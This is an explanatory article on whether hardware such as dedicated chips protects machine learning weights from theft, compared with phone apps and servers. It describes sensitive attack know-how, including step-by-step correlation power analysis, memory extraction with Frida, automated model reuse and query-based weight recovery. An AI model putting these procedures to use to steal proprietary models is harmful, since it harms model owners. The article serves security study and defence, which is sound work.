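# Does proprietary hardware keep a machine learning model secret? Hardware and software deployment compared

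## What has to stay secret, and why hardware is expected to protect it

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers choose its structure, and training on example data sets the numbers it multiplies by. Training can be very expensive, while copying the finished numbers costs almost nothing. The survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Potluri and Koushanfar, cites an estimate of over $100 million for training OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

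Many companies cannot keep those numbers on their own servers. For example, a manufacturer of portable ultrasound machines may use a network to mark suspicious tissue in the image. The machine has to work in clinics with poor connections, so the model is stored inside it, and anyone who buys a machine, including a competitor, has physical access to the model. The manufacturer can store the model as a file for an ordinary processor to run or put it into a special chip, which seems safer.

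### Architecture, weights and behaviour

The architecture of a network is the number, type, size and order of its layers; some papers call these settings hyperparameters. The weights are the numbers learned in training. A single neuron with three inputs computes

c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

where the x's are the inputs and the w's the weights. The bias b is a learned constant and counts as a weight too. The architecture determines that there are three inputs and one sum, and the weights determine what the sum comes to. Whoever has both can run an identical copy on any suitable computer.

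A model's behaviour is the relation between its inputs and outputs. A product can't hide this completely from its users, because every use reveals an input and its output. An attacker can collect many such pairs and train a second network to imitate the original. Potluri and Koushanfar point out that the imitation may be skewed, since the attacker usually lacks the original training data.

How much a thief needs to recover depends on the motive. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025), which proposes a chip with built-in weights, lists motives including piracy, studying a competitor's design, and preparing attacks on the model's decisions. Exact recovery of every weight, bit for bit, would serve all of these. A pirate needs only a working copy, which performs about as well as the original even though some weights differ. A competitor may learn enough from the architecture alone.

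### Four forms of deployment

In the simplest case, ordinary software runs a model stored as a file. The program loads the architecture and weights into memory, where whoever controls the machine can read them. Li estimates that an intermediate programmer could extract them in less than an hour with existing software tools.

A manufacturer can instead compile the model for a commercial accelerator, a chip (or part of one) that runs neural networks fast. The compiled file follows the chip's own format, which the vendor may not document. The weights usually still sit in a separate memory. In the typical accelerator that Potluri and Koushanfar describe, the central matrix unit reads them from memory outside the chip. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review of attacks and defences, note that an attacker can probe the wires between the chip and this memory.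 The attacker can also remove the memory and read it in another machine, because its contents survive for a while without power. Stacking the memory in the same package as the processor removes the exposed wires.

To make a dedicated circuit, the designer builds the hardware around one network and turns its layers into blocks of circuitry. Many such circuits run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer can configure after manufacture by loading a file called a bitstream. The weights may still be stored in ordinary memory on the chip.

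The last form fixes the weights permanently in silicon. The Toronto company Taalas did this in 2026 with its HC1. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an 815-square-millimetre chip that holds Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B in mask ROM, a type of memory that the factory writes once. As heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes, the chip cannot run any other model. Customers can still fine-tune the model with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of additional weights stored in rewritable memory.

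Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, so a thief could download everything that the fixed part of the HC1 hides. A customer's own contribution would be in the adapters, which reach the chip from outside like any other data.

### Where the expectation comes from

The European standards body ETSI states this expectation cautiously in *The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022). It adopts the view of an earlier ETSI report that secure hardware is "one of the main approaches against side-channel attacks and unauthorized memory access". (A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information about the data.) Secure hardware here means hardware with protective functions, above all trusted execution environments, which are processor modes that isolate and encrypt a program's memory. An accelerator without these functions does not qualify. ETSI called specialised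 AI processors a "grey area" and knew of no trusted execution environment for them in 2022.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a paper on future computer systems, goes further and holds that weights burned into transistors create "a true physical moat". It supports this with a comparison to Intel, whose intellectual property lies partly in its manufacturing process. The comparison only explains why a rival would struggle to make the same chip. A rival who reads the weights out of the chip can run them on a graphics processor (GPU) instead.

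*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, treats strong protection as a task still ahead. It proposes a "secure weight module", a device that would store the weights and carry out all computation inside a tamper-resistant boundary, with only a minimal interface to the outside. It argues that trusted execution environments offer some security but were not designed for sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

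Chip vendors' own statements provide less evidence of this belief than one might expect. Taalas promotes its first model with "sub-millisecond speed and near-zero cost". AMD, which agreed to buy Taalas on August 6, 2026 (Harold, *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference*), stressed performance and efficiency. Google, however, engaged the consultancy NCC Group (2024) in April and May 2024 to analyse the security benefits and risks of AI hardware on personal and edge devices (those outside data centres).

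There are still good technical reasons to expect some protection from hardware. A chip with built-in weights contains no model file to copy, and it may lack a usable debugging interface. Manufacturers do build test access into chips, and an attacker can use it to read internal states, but Potluri and Koushanfar expect such attacks mostly at outside testing firms or during tests in the field, where that access is available. An undocumented design also slows the attacker, who must first find out which part of the chip computes what, and when.

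Parallelism is probably the best reason. A small processor performs one multiplication after another, and each affects the power consumption separately. An accelerator performs many at once, so a probe measures their sum. Lee and colleagues add that accelerators mostly follow a predetermined schedule. On some microcontrollers, how long an arithmetic operation takes depends on the data, but a dedicated circuit can finish it in a fixed number of cycles, in which case an attacker who measures timing learns little more than how long each layer takes.

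It is harder to judge how much parallelism protects a model in practice, because researchers have studied parallel hardware less. By Potluri and Koushanfar's count, 64% of published attacks and defences concern serial hardware, while parallel accelerators dominate the market.

### Three attackers

The user with physical access owns or borrows the device and can take his time. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a classification of physical attacks on neural networks, give the example of a hospital employee who fits an electromagnetic probe to a portable ultrasound machine. He can also buy an identical device to practise on. With laboratory equipment, he can learn much more. Lee and colleagues report that researchers have recovered entire chip designs by removing a chip's layers one at a time and photographing each.

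A program sharing the machine typically belongs to another customer of the same cloud provider. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes how such a program can watch the cache, a small fast memory that several programs share, or measure delays when a GPU switches between customers. An attacker can also measure power remotely, because some processors offer a software interface for power monitoring, and on a shared FPGA the attacker can place a measuring circuit next to the victim's.

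An attacker who can only send queries sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal states. Mathematical attacks can still recover weights this way, but Potluri and Koushanfar describe them as usually limited to networks of two or three layers. They judge that access to the internal states through hardware makes an attack many orders of magnitude more powerful, both in the number of queries required and in accuracy.

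### Side channels, traces and leakage models

Side channels exist because computation is a physical process. A circuit draws more power when more of its bits switch, moving charges radiate, and some operations take longer with one value than with another. The attacker only observes the device as it runs normally. Horváth and colleagues distinguish this from fault attacks, in which someone disturbs the device to cause errors. Lee and colleagues stress that this leakage is inherent in the hardware, so a designer cannot simply fix it like a software bug.

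A trace is a recording of a side channel during one run of the model, for example power consumption sampled many millions of times a second. Convolution and pooling layers have different workloads, so they leave different patterns even in a single trace. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, simple power analysis, which uses one or a few traces, can reveal the boundaries between layers. Recovering the weights generally requires statistics over many traces, because the noise in a single trace hides the effect of one multiplication.

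A leakage model is a rule that predicts the measured signal from the data. The usual rules count bits. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of its 1 bits, and the Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits in which they differ. If a register changes from 00001111 to 00011111, the new value has a Hamming weight of 5, but the Hamming distance is only 1. An attacker who works with Hamming distance might write the power at that moment as

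P = a · HD(old value, new value) + noise

where a is a constant of the device. An attacker who knows the input x can guess a weight w, work out the product, count its bits and compare the prediction with the traces; correlation power analysis turns this comparison into a statistical test.

Cryptographers developed these methods in the 1990s, and smart cards were an early target. A bank card contains a secret key that its holder is not supposed to read, even though the holder carries the card and a card reader supplies its power. The owner of a shipped model is in much the same position as the bank, but has a much larger secret to protect. Li contrasts the 128 to 256 bits of a typical key with the billions of parameters in a language model.

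Horváth and colleagues list 27 attacks that apply these methods to neural networks. Twelve of them recover only the architecture. Every attack on the weights requires knowing the architecture. Four of these attacks recover it themselves, and the others assume that the attacker already has it. The attacks also differ in how many bits of each weight they recover. Eight recovered bits can give an 8-bit integer weight exactly but only an approximation of a 32-bit floating-point weight. All the targets are ordinary processors, GPUs or FPGAs, and none has its weights fixed in silicon at the factory. Horváth and colleagues assume throughout that the target has no countermeasures.

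### Which attacks a chip closes

All software runs on hardware that emits signals, so hardware attacks can target software deployments too. If the ultrasound manufacturer keeps the model in a file, a thief with a probe could measure the machine that runs it, but he has no reason to do so while he can copy the file. The security of a deployment therefore depends on which easier attacks it prevents and how much effort the remaining ones take. ETSI similarly observes that the effort of power analysis can be prohibitive, and it calls a quantitative estimate of that effort essential.

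Putting a model in a chip removes an easy attack if the model was previously in a readable file. But if it was on the company's own server, putting it in a chip in the customer's hands allows physical attacks that a distant user could not attempt. Accelerators also usually depend on a host processor, and Lee and colleagues warn that someone who gains full control of that processor may read the data it passes to the accelerator, without attacking the accelerator itself.

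Li attempts the kind of estimate that ETSI asks for. His design would build a language model's weights into the chip's wiring and logic, and he claims that this raises the cost of extracting them from $2,000 to over $50,000. These figures are rough. Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that the software attack needs no equipment budget and that the physical attack takes three to six months in a laboratory that rents for $5,000 to $10,000 a day, so $50,000 would pay for only five to ten days. Li has only simulations and FPGA prototypes, not a finished chip, and he did not try to extract weights from any of them.

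Li concedes that a determined attacker might get below his $50,000 barrier with a side-channel attack. Because the weights never change, they produce the same power signature each time, and an attacker could average measurements over millions of cycles. Li prices the oscilloscope at $50,000 and the probes at $20,000, but a laboratory can reuse both on the next target. Masking the logic and adding noise to the power supply would help, but would increase chip area and power use by 10 to 20%. The manufacturer would have to decide on these measures before production, since a chip with fixed weights cannot receive a new model after the old one has leaked.

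## Software deployment: models in phone apps and behind an interface

Phone apps with built-in models provide a baseline for judging hardware protection, because every customer receives the model as ordinary software. An Android app is a compressed archive that anyone can download and unpack. The developer usually puts the model in the folder for images and other resources, as a file in a standard format such as Google's TensorFlow Lite. The file contains both the architecture and the weights, so copying it is enough to steal the model.

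The stolen file may be less precise than the company's original, because developers often round the weights to save space. TensorFlow Lite files are also meant only for running a model and can't be trained further in that form, but *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, a survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes a tool that converts them back into a form that supports training.

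A developer can encrypt the file, but with standard encryption, calculating with the encrypted weights gives meaningless results. The app therefore has to decrypt the model before running it, so the key must reach the phone too. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a paper on protecting language models in phones, points out that phones are prone to jailbreaking, which removes the operating system's restrictions. The owner of a jailbroken phone can read the decrypted weights in the app's memory, unless the app runs the model inside a trusted execution environment. Some methods can compute directly on encrypted data, but they are very slow.

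### Taking models from packages and memory

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) measured how well app developers protected their models. It found machine learning models in 1,468 of 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and 602 of those 1,468 apps (41%) did not encrypt their models at all. The study distinguished encrypted files from plain ones by their entropy, which is highest when all byte values occur equally often. Encrypted files came close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while plain models typically had between 3.5 and 7.5.

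Only 26% of the machine learning apps on Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 66% in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant. The models were worth stealing, since the supplier Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline.

For the encrypted models, Sun and colleagues ran the apps on their own phones and used Frida, a widely available tool that inserts code into a running program. They copied large blocks of memory just before the app released them as no longer needed, because by then it had loaded and decrypted the whole model. They searched the copies for typical layer names such as "conv1", or for a block of exactly the same size as the encrypted file. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package again. The researchers still found the models in memory, because the app had to undo both layers of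 encryption to use them.

The researchers tried this on 82 apps but could start the machine learning function in only 29. Some of the Chinese apps, for example, required a local bank account or phone number. They extracted models from 18 of the 29, which is 62%, although the paper gives 66%. The sample is small and excludes the apps that the researchers could not operate. But many developers buy their models from the same suppliers, and the models from those 18 apps also appeared in others, so the thefts affected 347 apps in total. The researchers attributed the 11 failures to the limits of their tool, which they had deliberately kept simple to imitate an attacker of moderate skill.

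They also informed 12 major vendors, including Google, Facebook and Tencent, and five replied. One was waiting for hardware support to encrypt its models securely.

### Using the app's own code

An attacker may be able to use a model without extracting it. Suppose an app contains a function that takes a photograph and returns the position of a face. An attacker who can insert code into the running app can call this function with his own photographs. The app then checks its licence, decrypts the model, prepares the image and runs the network, just as it would for a normal user. The attacker gets the result without knowing the weights, the decryption key or the file format.

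*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) automated this attack. The tool first finds the compiled libraries that run an app's models. It then traces the calls to these libraries back to the outermost functions that start the service, and works out the order in which the app calls those functions and the values it passes. Finally, it writes a script that makes the same calls through Frida. Generating a script took about a minute on average.

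The researchers began with 427,471 popular free apps from Google Play and identified 2,207 with machine learning on the device. They removed those that crashed or had no recognisable service, which left 1,511. The tool reused the models in 1,250 of these, or 82.73%. The paper appeared in 2024, but the researchers selected the apps in September 2021, so the result is weak evidence about the protection in today's apps.

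The results by type of protection are surprising:

| How the app stores its models | Apps tested | Apps reused |
|---|---|---|
| Standard format, unencrypted | 401 | 274 (68%) |
| Custom format | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 (45%) |

A custom format can stop a thief from interpreting a copied file, but it gave no protection against this attack, because the app interprets the file for the attacker. Encryption may have helped a little, but only 85 apps used it, and when Ren and colleagues examined 50 of the failures by hand, they attributed them mostly to limitations of their analysis tools. Encryption alone does not hinder an attacker who lets the app decrypt the file.

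The 82.73% figure is therefore a rate of reuse and does not measure how many weights an attacker could recover. Ren and colleagues suggest that a thief could install the app on a rented server and offer its functions to others as a free service. The thief would still depend on the app and could not retrain the network or build it into a different product.

Anyone who owns a closed device can use its model in the same way, by feeding it inputs. Hardware has one advantage here, because a thief can install copies of an app on a thousand machines at no extra cost but would have to buy a thousand chips to get the same capacity.

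### More recent apps and language models

Researchers have found more apps with AI functions since 2021, possibly because the number of such apps has grown. *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, by Li, Dang and colleagues, identified 56,682 among more than seven million apps. That count includes apps that only connect to an AI service on a server.

It is less clear how many developers now protect their models. *TZ-LLM* says that most apps leave them completely unprotected, but it cites an earlier study for this. Sun and colleagues did not find a majority of apps doing this in 2021, but they did find that most individual models were unencrypted (4,254 of 6,522, or 65%).

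Extracting models from memory may have become harder. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried Sun and colleagues' method on several apps with encrypted models, and it failed for nearly half of the models. Sometimes the extracted model lacked the description of its inputs and outputs that a thief needs to use it. In other cases, the app used an unfamiliar decryption function, and the captured memory did not contain a valid model. Huang, Zheng and colleagues call model theft "far from trivial" where developers use their own encryption and software frameworks.

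Developers can also obfuscate a model, which means rewriting it so that it is hard to understand but still gives the same answers. One such tool, DynaMO, changes the weights and pairs up operations so that the changes cancel out only when both operations run. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that with DynaMO, an attacker could extract 52.52% of the weights, down from 98.76%, but memory use rose by 28.1%. They argue that obfuscation is inherently limited because the disguised parts must still compute the original function together when the app runs, so an attacker who watches it run can collect clues about the original.

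Some language models are now small enough for phones, including two versions of Google's Gemma 4 made for mobile devices. Google publishes Gemma's weights, so only a developer's own fine-tuning is secret, as with the Llama model in Taalas's chip. An attacker who wants the fine-tuned weights can use the public version as a guide.

An attack called ArrowMatch recovers private weights from systems in which a trusted execution environment runs part of the computation and sends the rest, with the weights disguised, to a faster processor outside. The weights of a neuron form a vector, a list of numbers with a direction and a length. Fine-tuning a public model tends to change the directions only slightly, and the light disguises that ArrowMatch defeats leave them recognisable. The attacker compares the disguised vectors with those of the public model, finds the matching pairs and recovers the private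 weights. ArrowCloak, a defence proposed with the attack, randomises the directions before the weights leave the protected area.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues note that research on phone models still concentrates on image recognition. There is much less evidence on the theft of language models from real apps. A thief can copy a large file as exactly as a small one, but the size of language models may slow the theft slightly, since the 15 extracted models that Sun and colleagues describe were all 20 megabytes or smaller.

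### Watermarks

A watermark helps an owner prove that someone else is using a stolen model. The owner changes some of the weights so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer whenever the input contains a secret trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a photograph. If a competitor's app gives the same wrong answers to images with the square, it probably contains the stolen model. The owner can test this without access to the competitor's weights.

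Many app developers lack the expertise to watermark their models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues therefore built THEMIS, a tool that app stores could use to add watermarks to the apps developers submit. It extracts the model from the app, rebuilds it in an editable form, calculates the necessary changes to the weights and puts the marked model back. It succeeded with 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81.14%). Since THEMIS has to extract a model before marking it, extraction worked in at least 327 fairly recent apps.

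The watermark does not keep the weights secret. A thief can still study them or run the model privately, and the owner can't test for the watermark until the model appears in a product. Huang, Zheng and colleagues add that a thief can weaken the evidence by converting the model to another framework or by having the app alter its inputs and outputs. Watermarking can also make the model less accurate. Accuracy fell by up to 12.76% where the tool had no list of the model's output categories.

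### Models that stay on the owner's server

A company can avoid all these attacks on the file and the phone's memory by keeping the model on its own server. The app sends a photograph over the internet and receives an answer. This was already common in 2021, when Sun and colleagues counted 1,341 apps that used remote models and 1,468 with models on the device. With a remote model, an outside attacker can only send queries and collect answers.

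The simpler way to exploit the model's answers is to train a copy on them. Probabilities are more useful for this than labels, because an answer like "80% dog, 15% wolf" also shows how close the model came to a different answer.

Ren and colleagues tried a version of this on a phone app that estimates whether a person is smiling. They used their script to query the app with a public collection of face photographs and trained copies on between 3,000 and 24,000 of the answers. They then altered photographs slightly to fool each copy and tested whether these also fooled the original. The attacks succeeded against the original 11% of the time with 3,000 training images and 42% with 24,000, so more answers brought the copy closer to the original, but it remained clearly different. The experiment did not measure how accurately the copies recognised smiles, so it does not show that any of them worked.

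A copy trained this way has its own weights and often its own architecture. It may imitate the original well on familiar inputs and badly on unusual ones the attacker never tried. The attacker also needs many queries, and a server's operator can charge for each one, limit how many a customer sends and look for suspicious patterns. None of these defenses could protect the phone app, because Ren and colleagues ran it on their own phone.

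The second method calculates the weights from the answers. It works on networks whose neurons use ReLU, a function that replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Take a network with a single such neuron and two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = v · max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here v is the weight that the next layer gives to the neuron's output. Let the secret values be v = 2, w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1 and b = 6. The attacker sets x₂ to 0 and slowly raises x₁. The output stays at zero until x₁ reaches −2, then rises by 6 for each unit of x₁. Beyond this bend, he raises x₂ instead, and the output falls by 2 per unit. So he knows that v·w₁ = 6 and v·w₂ = −2, which means w₁ = −3w₂. The sum inside the neuron is zero at the bend, so b = 2w₁.

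Only a common factor remains unknown. The values v = 1, w₁ = 6, w₂ = −2 and b = 12 would produce the same answers, so the attacker can't distinguish the two sets by querying the model. He can't be sure of recovering the exact weights, but he doesn't need them, because either set gives him a network that behaves identically to the original.

In a larger network, each neuron adds its own bend. The attacker searches for the bends and compares the slopes on either side of each one to isolate that neuron's contribution. This gets much harder with depth. The second layer receives its inputs from the first, so the attacker cannot set them freely and has to solve the first layer before starting on the second. Small errors in solving the first layer then distort the results for every later layer. This helps explain why such attacks rarely get beyond two or three layers.

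The attacker also needs precise numerical answers, because he cannot measure the slopes directly if the server returns only a label or a rounded percentage. The method does not work on networks that use smooth functions instead of ReLU, as many language models do, because their outputs have no sharp bends.

A closed device that answers queries is exposed to both methods, however well its casing protects the weights. It may be easier to attack than a server, because its owner can query it continuously without the manufacturer noticing. The manufacturer can slow the device down or restrict what it reports. For example, an ultrasound machine that only outlines suspicious tissue reveals less per image than one that also displays a probability. But such restrictions do not stop the owner from measuring the device's side channels while it answers.

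## A small network on a microcontroller

A microcontroller is a small computer on one chip, with a processor, working memory and permanent storage for a program. Fitness trackers, smart home devices and some cryptocurrency hardware wallets contain one. Because its processor handles numbers one at a time, a microcontroller is the simplest device for explaining correlation power analysis (CPA).

A network on a microcontroller is ordinary software, like a model in a phone app. The developer trains it on a larger computer and writes the calculation as a C program. A compiler then turns the program and the weights into a single file, which the manufacturer loads into the chip. The owner of the device can't copy this file as easily as a file in an app, because the manufacturer can block the commands that read the stored program back out and can switch off JTAG, a standard debugging port that exposes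 the processor's internal state. In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues assumed that the manufacturer had taken these precautions, and recovered the weights from the chip's electromagnetic radiation.

### How the processor computes a neuron

A microcontroller works through a neuron's sum one product at a time and keeps a running total, the partial sum:

sₖ = sₖ₋₁ + wₖxₖ

The running sum usually starts from s₀ = 0. After the last product, the processor adds the bias and applies an activation function such as ReLU.

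The processor sends each new partial sum to memory over parallel wires called the data bus. Batina and colleagues explain that a microcontroller sets all these wires to 0 before every instruction. The number of wires that then change equals the number of 1 bits in the new value, so the Hamming weight is a suitable leakage model here.

*Leaky Nets* (2021) describes an easy way to measure the power by placing a 10-ohm resistor between the power supply and the chip's supply pin. The voltage across the resistor rises with the current the chip draws. The attacker can instead hold a small electromagnetic probe over the chip, without modifying the circuit board. CPA works the same way on both kinds of recording.

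### Correlation power analysis step by step

The attacker recovers the weights in the order in which the processor uses them:

1. Send the device many known inputs, usually random ones, and record a trace for each.
2. List the candidates for the first weight. An 8-bit weight has 256.
3. For each candidate and each input, calculate the partial sum that the processor would have stored, and count its 1 bits.
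4. Compare these predictions with the traces, and keep the candidate with the highest correlation.
5. Include the recovered weight in the partial sum and repeat the procedure for the next weight.
6. When a layer is complete, calculate its outputs and use them as the known inputs of the next layer.

The comparison in step 4 uses Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )

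Here hᵢ is the predicted number of 1 bits for input i, tᵢ is the measured signal, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. When r is 1, the prediction and the signal rise and fall in exact proportion, and when r is 0, they have no linear relation. Adding a constant background to the signal or multiplying it by a positive factor doesn't change r, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many millivolts one bit contributes. He also doesn't need to know exactly when the processor stores the product, because he can calculate r for every moment in the traces and look for a peak.

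The method is fast because it tests each weight separately. A neuron with 50 weights of 8 bits has 256⁵⁰ combinations, a number with 121 digits, but testing one weight at a time takes only 50 × 256 = 12,800 candidates. The attacker can also use the same traces for many weights, since each trace covers a whole run of the network. Batina and colleagues conclude that the effort grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

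Depth is also less of an obstacle for an attacker using CPA than for one who can only send queries. Neither can freely set the second layer's inputs, but CPA only requires knowing them, and the attacker can calculate them from the first layer.

### An example without noise

Suppose a chip uses whole-number weights from 1 to 7 and the secret weight is 3. The attacker sends the inputs 1, 5, 7 and 10. The processor stores the products 3, 15, 21 and 30, which are 11, 1111, 10101 and 11110 in binary. These contain 2, 4, 3 and 4 ones. Without noise, the signal is proportional to the number of ones.

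The table shows what each candidate predicts. The partial sum starts from 0 in the middle columns and from 1 in the last two.

| Candidate | 1 bits, starting from 0 | Correlation | 1 bits, starting from 1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 0.43 | 1, 2, 1, 3 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 0.43 | 2, 3, 4, 3 | 0.43 |
| 3 (true) | 2, 4, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 1, 1, 3, 5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 0.43 | 2, 3, 4, 3 | 0.43 |
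| 5 | 2, 3, 3, 3 | 0.87 | 2, 3, 2, 4 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 2, 4, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 3, 5, 4, 5 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.94 |

When the sum starts from 0, candidate 5 is wrong for two of the four inputs but still reaches 0.87. Candidate 6 ties with the true weight because each of its products is twice the true one, and doubling a binary number only shifts its bits one place to the left.

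Now suppose an earlier product has already made the partial sum 1, and the attacker knows this sum. The processor stores 4, 16, 22 and 31, which have 1, 1, 3 and 5 ones in binary. Candidate 6 would give sums of 7, 31, 43 and 61, and its correlation falls to 0.45. The tie disappears because doubling the product no longer doubles the whole sum. However, candidate 7 now has a correlation of 0.94, and a little noise could put it ahead of the correct weight. Four inputs are too few for a real attack, which needs hundreds or thousands.

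The attacker also has to be sure of the starting value. If he had mistakenly doubled the earlier weight too, he would start from 2, and candidate 6 would fit perfectly again. But a doubled set of weights is often impossible, because doubling any weight above 3 gives a number this chip can't store.

### Reading the architecture by eye

To use correlation power analysis (CPA), an attacker must know when the processor computes each product. On a small processor, simple power analysis of a single power or electromagnetic trace reveals much of this timing.

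Batina and colleagues ran a network with six neurons in a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) on an ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller. The multiplications and the activation function left such different patterns in the trace that the researchers could count the six neurons. They could do the same for networks with two and three hidden layers. In the trace of a larger network, a pattern of 20 multiplications and a ReLU appeared 50 times in one stretch, which fits a layer of 50 neurons with 20 inputs each. They identified the type of activation function by how long it took.

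The boundaries between layers were harder to see, because every layer consists of the same operations. To find them, Batina and colleagues tested whether a neuron belonged to the first layer or the second. A first-layer neuron receives the network's inputs, while a second-layer neuron receives the outputs of neurons already recovered. They ran correlation power analysis (CPA) under both assumptions and chose the one with the higher correlation.

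Simple power analysis also works on a faster chip with a widely used software library. In *Like an Open Book?* (2023), Joud, Moellic and colleagues applied it to networks built with ARM's CMSIS-NN library and running on the Cortex-M7, a high-end 32-bit microcontroller. They extracted the architecture from an electromagnetic trace by simple pattern recognition. They found a few cases difficult but consider the attack much less complex than recovering weights.

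Changing the order of the calculations doesn't necessarily hide the architecture. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) proposes performing the multiplications in random order to protect the weights, but reports that the number of neurons per layer remained visible in the power traces.

### The weights in CSI NN

Batina and colleagues tested their method first on the ATmega328P, whose signal is very clear, and then on a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. They opened the chips' packages to get better measurements. They expected that better antennas would make the attack work on unopened chips, but did not test this. The networks had no protection against side-channel attacks.

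Most of the weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers. This format resembles scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (a power of two) and 23 for the fraction, which holds the digits. Testing all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) bit patterns for each weight would take a long time, so Batina and colleagues assumed that the weights lay between −5 and 5 and at first tested them only in steps of 0.01. The small processor also made their task easier because it handles a 32-bit number as four bytes, which they could attack separately.

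About 1,000 traces were enough to tell the right candidate from the wrong ones on the ATmega328P. The Cortex-M3 took about twice as many measurements, which added roughly 20 seconds.

In one test, the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. Batina and colleagues argue that weights can be an easier target than encryption keys, because a network still works with slightly wrong weights, while a key with a single wrong bit decrypts nothing.

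They then recovered three larger networks from the Cortex-M3:

| Network | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers (50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons), for analysing side-channel traces | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Four hidden layers of 200 neurons, for handwritten digits | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| Convolutional network with seven layers, for small colour photographs | 78.47% | 78.11% |

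The recovered networks are working copies. In the digit network, the recovered weights were off by 0.0025 on average, which is far from exact, but this lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

The first network in the table is also worth stealing. Security laboratories use networks like it to test whether chips leak their keys, and they keep these networks as trade secrets. One run took 9.8 milliseconds. The researchers averaged ten runs for each trace, which took slightly over a second. They recorded only two layers at a time because their oscilloscope could not capture a full run at a useful resolution.

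The convolutional network used 8-bit weights, so each weight had fewer possible values, but finding the right one took many more traces. The researchers needed about 50,000 traces when the program stored each product in a larger variable, and 10,000 when it converted the product to 8 bits first. The programmer's choice of data type therefore changed the number of traces needed by a factor of about five on the same chip.

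### Recovering all 32 bits

In *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*, Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) argue that *CSI NN* gives incomplete evidence for recovering a whole network. They object that it describes how to attack one weight but not the problems that arise when extending the attack to the full network, and that it doesn't mention biases. The accuracy figures show that the copies worked, but an attacker would still have to work out parts of the procedure.

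Joud and colleagues tried to recover weights to full floating-point precision from a Cortex-M7 without opening its package. The chip's hardware unit performs a floating-point multiplication in one clock cycle, so the signal is shorter than on a chip that multiplies in software. They recorded 150,000 runs for a single multiplication and averaged them in groups of 50, which left 3,000 traces with less noise.

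To avoid testing 4.3 billion candidates, the researchers began with the 65,536 combinations of the exponent and the first eight bits of the fraction and discarded values that were implausible for a weight. They kept the candidates with the highest correlation and searched smaller and smaller intervals around them. For a weight of 0.793281, the error was about 0.00000004, close to the limit of the format's precision.

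Recovering a whole neuron was harder because the attacker can predict each partial sum only if he has the earlier weights right. An early mistake therefore spoils the predictions for the rest of the neuron and changes its calculated output, which he needs for the next layer. Errors matter less to an attacker who only wants a working copy, but a large one still misleads him about everything that follows.

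The sign of a weight has to be recovered separately from its size. ReLU never produces a negative number, so every input to a later layer is zero or positive, and weights of 2 and −2 give products that differ only in the floating-point sign bit. Joud and colleagues compared successive partial sums instead. If the second product has the same sign as the first, the total moves further from zero, and if it has the opposite sign, the total moves towards zero or crosses it. This shows which weights share a sign, and the output of the ReLU then shows whether the signs are right or all reversed. In a simulation with little noise, the method got every sign right in 78.8% of neurons.

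The attacker must also assign the weights to the right neurons. All the neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, so several candidates can correlate well, each when its neuron is calculating. Joud and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the order of the neurons, and they took each match from a later point in the trace than the previous match.

The researchers' largest test on the real chip used a network with five hidden layers and 64 weights. They recovered every weight to within about 0.000007. But they had made the test easy, since all the weights were positive, there were no biases, and the network was untrained. They knew the architecture, and assumed that the attacker could use an identical device to find out roughly when each operation takes place. They had also compiled their program without optimisation, so that it wrote every result to memory.

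Recovering the biases remained an unsolved problem. The processor adds each bias to the sum without multiplying it by an input, and if the sum is large, rounding can erase a small bias. For example, a 32-bit floating-point number near 100,000 can change only in steps of about 0.008, so adding a bias of 0.001 has no effect. In simulations, Joud and colleagues recovered 96.8% of the weights to within 0.001, but only 35.8% of the biases. They suggest choosing inputs that keep the sum small.

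The researchers expected 8-bit networks to be easier to recover, because each weight and bias has only 256 possible values, although the attacker also needs the scaling factor that converts these integers to ordinary numbers. They thought complete recovery might be possible, but doubted that it was practical with modern models on real devices.

### Practising on a known copy

An attacker using CPA has to assume how the signal depends on the data. An attacker with a second device can measure this instead. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a template attack, in which the attacker owns a device of the same type as the target and can load it with weights of his choice.

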